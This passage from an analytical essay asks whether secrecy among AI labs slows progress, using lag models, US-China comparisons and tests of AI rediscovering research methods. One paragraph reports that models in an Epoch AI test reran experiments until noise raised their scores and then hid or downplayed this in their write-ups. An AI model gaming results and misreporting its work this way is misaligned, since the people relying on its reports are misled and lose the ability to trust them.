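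Distillation and following seem to be the strongest explanations, because they help only labs that are behind and there is direct evidence for both. Openness probably contributes too, since the adoption histories show Chinese labs using one another's discoveries, some of which saved a lot of compute. But the other explanations could account for the whole gap, so the Chinese labs' success doesn't establish a minimum effect of sharing.

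Amazon's position is another reason for caution, because published reports weren't enough to bring its model, Ergo, level with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ergo is about three months further behind, even though Amazon has plenty of money and chips and can read every Chinese report. Amazon may have put less effort into its model, distilled less from others, or missed out on knowledge that Chinese labs exchange in person.

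The benefits of openness may be clearer among newcomers. Lambert was impressed by how well a new team at the electronics company Xiaomi was doing, and the delivery company Meituan also builds strong general-purpose models. Both companies could start from other labs' published architectures and methods, but their progress has been in catching up.

### What a change in the gap would show

Lambert expected the gap to widen in 2026 as training became more expensive. By July he thought it was narrowing, and said he was starting to think that Chinese labs get more from each dollar. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53.

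If the gap narrowed while the difference in compute stayed the same, Chinese labs would be improving their efficiency faster than American ones. Either their openness or an increase in distillation could explain that, and the American labs' new defences against distillation offer a way to test which. If the defences block most distillation and Chinese models still keep up through 2027, distillation was probably less important than it now appears. If the Chinese labs fall behind soon after the defences take effect, distillation was probably more important than their sharing.

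A steady gap between US and Chinese labs means that both groups are improving at the same speed. If the Chinese labs copied whatever the US labs released, the gap would stay steady however much the Chinese labs shared among themselves. A steady gap also can't show whether the US labs would move faster if they shared, because it only measures the Chinese labs' progress relative to theirs.

A widening gap would suggest that the American labs' advantages were growing faster than the Chinese labs' gains from openness. The most likely cause would be compute, since export controls limit how many chips Chinese companies can buy. Sharing could still have helped the Chinese labs, which might have fallen even further behind without it.

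A clear and lasting Chinese lead, achieved with less compute, would be the strongest evidence that openness speeds progress, because Chinese labs couldn't easily gain such a lead by distilling US models or following US research. Even then, talent could be the reason. So far, Epoch AI has found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 came from the United States.

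## How large the effect could be, and what automated research changes

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much faster AI would improve if the leading labs shared their methods. The model below uses assumed numbers, so it only illustrates how the answer depends on the diffusion lag and a few other quantities.

### A model of labs that learn from rivals late

Suppose there are N equally good labs, and each produces new ideas in proportion to the ideas it can already use. A lab can use its own ideas at once and its rivals' ideas after a lag of L years. If x(t) is the stock of ideas that each lab has produced by time t, then

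dx/dt = k[x(t) + (N − 1)x(t − L)]

where k measures how productive a lab's research is. If the stock grows at a steady rate s, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−sL) L years ago, so

s = k(1 + (N − 1)e^(−sL))

With instant sharing, L is zero and s = kN. If ideas never spread, s = k.

Suppose the stock of ideas represents the efficiency of a lab's software, meaning its training methods and data. If four labs' software would improve threefold a year with instant sharing, then s is ln 3, or about 1.10, and k is a quarter of that. With a three-month lag, the equation gives s = 0.93, which means the software improves 2.5-fold a year.

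Labs also buy more chips. If training compute grows fivefold a year regardless of how much the labs share, effective compute grows 15-fold a year with instant sharing.

| Lag | Software improvement per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0× | 15× | – |
| 3 months | 2.5× | 12.6× | 6% |
| 6 months | 2.3× | 11.4× | 10% |
| 12 months | 2.0× | 10.0× | 15% |
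| Ideas never spread | 1.3× | 6.6× | 30% |

The last column compares growth rates, which are the logarithms of the yearly factors. A 6% slowdown means the labs need about 12.8 months to make the progress they would make in 12 months with instant sharing. The effect is small partly because compute provides about 60% of the growth, and partly because software improves by only about a third in three months.

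A visible technique that needs fresh pretraining probably takes five to nine months to spread between closed labs. The modeled lag should be shorter, because a rival can build on an idea once its own small experiments confirm it, before it trains a full-size model. Three to six months seems reasonable for visible techniques. Techniques that leave no obvious trace in a finished model could take much longer to spread.

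Publication wouldn't eliminate the lag, since Chinese labs usually took five months or more to release a model using a technique they had read about. If openness cut the lag from six months to three, effective compute would grow about 4% faster.

### Is threefold the right starting point?

The threefold figure is close to an Epoch AI estimate quoted in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research group Forethought. Epoch estimated that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, which is 2.8-fold a year. The 95% interval is five to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Forethought thinks doubling every six months is more realistic once post-training improvements are included. At that rate, a three-month lag would slow effective compute growth by about 9%.

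The labs published their methods for most of that period, so it makes some sense to treat the estimate as the pace under openness. But if threefold is the pace with today's lags, the model gives a larger effect. Removing a three-month lag would then raise software improvement to 3.8-fold a year and speed up effective compute growth by 9%. Removing a six-month lag would raise it to fivefold and speed up growth by 19%. Cutting the lag from six months to three would speed up growth by only about 7%.

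Duplicated research matters at least as much as the lag. So far, the model has every lab finding different things. If a fraction q of each lab's experiments concern questions that all the labs are investigating, a rival's results on those questions add nothing by the time they arrive, and the equation becomes

s = k(1 + (N − 1)(1 − q)e^(−sL))

With a three-month lag and a quarter of experiments overlapping, the slowdown rises from 6% to 12%. With half overlapping, it is 17%. Both figures assume that sharing would let the labs replace every repeated experiment with a new one. They would be lower if labs still needed to repeat some experiments to check results or adapt them to their own systems.

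### Diminishing returns

The model also assumes that four labs find ideas four times as fast as one, and that ideas never get harder to find. Charles Jones, an economist who studies long-run growth, uses a more general equation:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas, R is the amount of research and δ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how well research works in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. If it is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as many, because they get in one another's way or find the same things.

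Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that ten people don't get ten times as much valuable work done in an hour as one person. One researcher who worked ten times as fast would lose nothing to coordination. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell studied this problem for automated research and found that progress may depend on how well millions of virtual researchers can divide, coordinate and recombine their work.

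A λ of 0.5 would make four sharing labs worth only two working alone. If the rivals' contribution shrinks from three labs' worth to one, a three-month lag slows effective compute growth by 4% instead of 6%, and a 12-month lag by 11% instead of 15%. But λ may be low partly because researchers unknowingly repeat one another's work. Sharing could reduce that repetition and so raise λ. It couldn't do much to stop researchers from crowding into the same few promising ideas, and might make that worse.

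The other exponent, φ, describes how much existing ideas help researchers find new ones. In the lag model, φ is 1, so secrecy permanently lowers the growth rate. If φ is below 1, each further improvement takes more work, and long-run growth depends on how fast research effort grows. Secrecy then slows growth only temporarily, but the labs remain a fixed distance behind where they would otherwise have been.

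For example, suppose φ is 0.5 and research effort grows fast enough to keep software improving threefold a year. A three-month lag would keep the labs a little over two months behind where they would be if they shared instantly, and a 12-month lag would keep them about seven and a half months behind. If they started sharing, progress would speed up for a while and then return to its old rate.

It isn't clear which version better describes AI. Forethought found that software has probably improved faster than the research effort needed to improve it has grown. But those measurements are uncertain, and they describe a time when human researchers did almost all the work.

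### Scarce experiments and smaller budgets

A rival's ideas are less useful to a lab that has no spare chips to test them. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Asked to imagine that each employee had 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, the researchers expected this 900-fold increase in labour to make progress only 2 to 20 times as fast. Most said that the time needed to run experiments would be the main limit, and one said that experiments were already waiting for compute.

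If progress is proportional to labour raised to a fixed power, the interviewees' answers imply a power between about 0.1 and 0.44. Doubling a lab's staff would then speed up its progress by between 7% and 36%. The interviews took place in March 2024. The sample was small, and probably unrepresentative because the interviewers already knew the participants.

When experiment compute is scarce, a rival's suggestion is less useful, because the lab already has other ideas waiting to be tested, but a rival's result is more useful, because it can save the lab both the thinking and the test. Cotra uses a simple formula in which labour and experiment compute matter equally, so discoveries rise with the square root of each. In the earlier example, where a quarter of experiments overlapped, sharing allowed 23% more distinct experiments. By Cotra's formula, that would produce about 11% more discoveries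 if the labs saved no staff time, and 23% more if they saved staff time in the same proportion.

Lower investment could easily cancel a gain of this size. In the lag model, instant sharing would be no better than a three-month lag if it led each lab to produce 16% fewer ideas, or if it slowed the growth of training compute from fivefold to 4.2-fold a year. A rule that took away much of a lab's advantage over its competitors could plausibly cut investment by that much. Gan's racing model is an extreme version of this effect, in which publishing everything immediately removes nearly all the hurry.

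### If the labs pooled what they know

Labs that started sharing would also benefit immediately, because each would receive its rivals' existing secrets. *A small observation about the AI arms race*, a short online post, suggests that several secretive labs might be able to train much stronger models by combining their insights than any of them could alone. If the labs decided to cooperate only when they were close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, progress could suddenly become much faster than its past rate suggested.

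In the lag model, pooling would multiply each lab's stock of usable ideas by

J = N / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−sL))

| Lag before pooling | Immediate gain in efficiency | Equivalent progress at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2× | Under 1 month |
| 12 months | 1.6× | 2.4 months |
| Ideas never spread | 4× | 9 months |

The jump is therefore large only if the labs have kept important secrets from one another for a long time. The gain could also be smaller than the table's figures, because techniques from different labs may provide some of the same improvements. The labs would also need time to get the full gain. They could add some post-training methods to their existing models, but a new architecture or a better data mix would have to wait for the next pretraining run.

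A merger would go further by combining the labs' chips. If four equal labs replaced their separate training runs with one run four times as large, the extra compute would be worth about six months of progress at 15-fold growth a year. Publishing recipes doesn't provide this benefit, because each lab still trains its own model on its own chips.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers a merger of this kind. Pooled compute would tend to speed up American development, but a single project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer projects could mean less innovation. China might respond by merging its own projects or by trying to slow the American one, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips come from. Forethought couldn't tell whether progress would be faster or slower overall, and described the analysis as a rough research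 note. It tentatively argued against a merger, mainly because of the danger of concentrating power rather than the effect on speed.

If labs published their methods but stayed separate, they would avoid the added bureaucracy of a merger and could keep several teams working on different ideas. A merged project could also pay for competing teams, but one set of managers would decide which teams got chips. That could reduce the variety of ideas, which is a good reason not to use a merger's effect on speed to estimate the effect of sharing.

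### Can AI rediscover a rival's method?

These calculations all assume that rediscovery takes a lab's researchers a lot of time. If AI could do it quickly, secrecy would waste much less time. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Owen and Bye described a direct test of this for Epoch AI. They chose a recent human invention that two models hadn't seen and asked the models to come up with something as good.

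The invention was a training method from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In ordinary reinforcement learning on code or maths, a model gets only a single score for each attempt, so it's hard to work out which part went wrong. The new method also uses written feedback, such as an error message. The model re-evaluates its attempt with the feedback in its input, and training then moves its original predictions closer to the new ones.

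Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to beat, with no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain by a generous measure, but it also slowed training. After adjusting for this, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%, and thought Sol had copied the useful part from older work. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

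Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, then played this down or left it out in their write-ups. A lab using these models would have to check every result, which would use up some of the time and compute it hoped to save.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 didn't fully match the paper's result, even though their training data probably included the paper. Astra came closest by rebuilding part of the method. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. These models still had difficulty implementing a published idea, much as human researchers at Chinese labs needed months to get one another's techniques working.

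This involves one invention and a small compute budget. The final training runs for DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero took about 50 times as many GPU-hours, so a big lab could run many more attempts.

Models did much better on a narrower problem. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested 18 models on training a small language model to a set level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. The starting method took 3,290 steps, and the best human entry took 2,600. The models had no internet access, but they had information that a better method existed. Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps after almost nine days on eight chips, closing 82% of the gap between the starting method and the best human entry. Claude Opus 5 closed 54% and GPT-5.6 Sol 36%.

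If Fable 5 had the eight chips to itself throughout, it used about 1,700 GPU-hours, or roughly $5,000 at $3 an hour, plus the cost of running Fable 5 itself. That is very little money for most of an improvement that took people much longer to achieve. But none of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked may have come from papers in the models' training data. Prime Intellect is also unsure that methods found this way would work in large models.

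The two tests differ mainly in how quickly a model could learn whether an idea worked. The small training problem gave clear feedback and rewarded many minor adjustments, whereas Epoch AI's test required a new idea and careful experiments. AI can probably already help a lab rediscover a rival's better settings, but it seems much less able to reinvent a new kind of training without help.

### Why cheap rediscovery might not end the waste

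If AI improves until it can reinvent most techniques within a few weeks, the lag would shrink and the lab would spend little on each rediscovery. With a one-month lag, the slowdown in the model is only 3% at the assumed current pace. Labs would struggle to keep secrets for long, even from a rival that never hired their staff or saw their papers.

Labs would still have to know what to look for. Epoch AI and Prime Intellect both told the models what to improve and gave them a way to measure it. A lab that doesn't suspect its rival has a better data-filtering method won't ask its AI to find one, unless research becomes cheap enough for the lab to look for improvements everywhere.

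Automation could also make duplication more common. Prime Intellect found that almost every model arrived at the same winning ideas, and that the better models stood out by running and interpreting experiments more carefully. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), an automated search took no more than ten rounds to find a reinforcement learning method that scored 69.4%, against 48.0% for a standard one, and a way to cut a small pretraining task from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. But the models often ran out of better ideas early. When the researchers trained the idea-generating model on its results, it settled on simple ideas, and its best ones didn't improve.

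If four labs give similar AI researchers similar problems, they may run many of the same experiments. The AI's labour might be nearly free, but each lab would still have to pay for the chips. The waste would therefore remain unless rediscovering a result also takes much less compute. Some researchers Forethought interviewed thought this could happen, because AI could catch subtle bugs, stop bad experiments early and learn more from small ones. Others expected little gain, since people at the labs already choose experiments well.

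### Faster research at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI already speeds up research at a leading lab comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For 11 weeks, a small team studied internal data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. It tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

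The twofold figure depends on the analysis. Different ways of treating the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including models from other labs lowered the estimate to 1.4. The benchmarks are also weighted towards tasks with clear answers, the same kind on which Prime Intellect's agents did well. METR's result is therefore compatible with Epoch AI's. AI can speed up research a great deal by writing code and running experiments, even if it rarely produces a new idea.

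Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. To avoid helping its rivals, it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could report the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed what it could and couldn't discuss. According to Mowshowitz, the missing material includes the analysis of what might limit further acceleration.

The redactions support the case against secrecy because they suggest that rivals lack something useful, but they don't show how useful it is. Redaction has little downside for Anthropic, so it would make sense even if the evidence could save a competitor only a few weeks. Competitors also learned a lot from what METR did publish, including that AI can apparently double the pace and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to going faster.

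### Why the same lag would cost more

A three-month-old idea is more out of date when research moves faster. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, reasons that better software must account for the extra progress at Anthropic, and that software would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. The table shows the lag model with a threefold speedup at all four labs. Because growth compounds, software that improved threefold a year with instant sharing would improve 27-fold a year at three times the speed.

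| Lag | Slowdown at the original pace | Slowdown when software research is three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3% | 10% |
| 3 months | 6% | 22% |
| 6 months | 10% | 30% |
| 12 months | 15% | 38% |

The slowdown grows because each month of lag now contains more new ideas and because software now provides most of the growth in effective compute. Even if the lag fell from three months to one, in line with the faster research, the slowdown would rise from 6% to 10%. It would stay at 6% only if rediscovery sped up more than research as a whole.

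These percentages come from a simple model at an extreme rate of growth, and diminishing returns could reduce them a lot. But they show why a lag that hardly matters today could become important. Buck Shlegeris, who thinks insiders have 2.5 months' worth of extra knowledge, similarly points out that this lead would cover far more progress if AI were improving much faster.

The lag could also grow, because rivals can't study or distil a model that stays inside the company. As Shlegeris notes, a lab whose AI had put it safely ahead would have less reason to release its best model. It could keep that model for its own research and sell a weaker one. When Anthropic held back a model called Mythos, it published test results a month after it began using the model internally, so outsiders had some idea of the model's abilities but couldn't examine it themselves.

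Outsiders may already underestimate how much AI progress has sped up. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

Keeping a model private also withholds a research tool. A lab that sells access to its best model lets other people use it to write code and run experiments. If the leading labs each kept their best models to themselves, every lab would have only its own models for research. Secrecy would then slow the labs with worse models because they lacked better ones, as well as because they hadn't heard about other labs' techniques.

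How much secrecy would slow the frontier depends on how close the labs are in research productivity. If four labs are equally productive, each lab's three rivals together produce three times as many ideas as it does, so each has a lot to learn from the others. If automation made one lab's research nine times as productive as each rival's, the three rivals together would produce only a third as many ideas as the leader. Secrecy would then greatly slow the followers, but the leader could continue almost as fast without their ideas.
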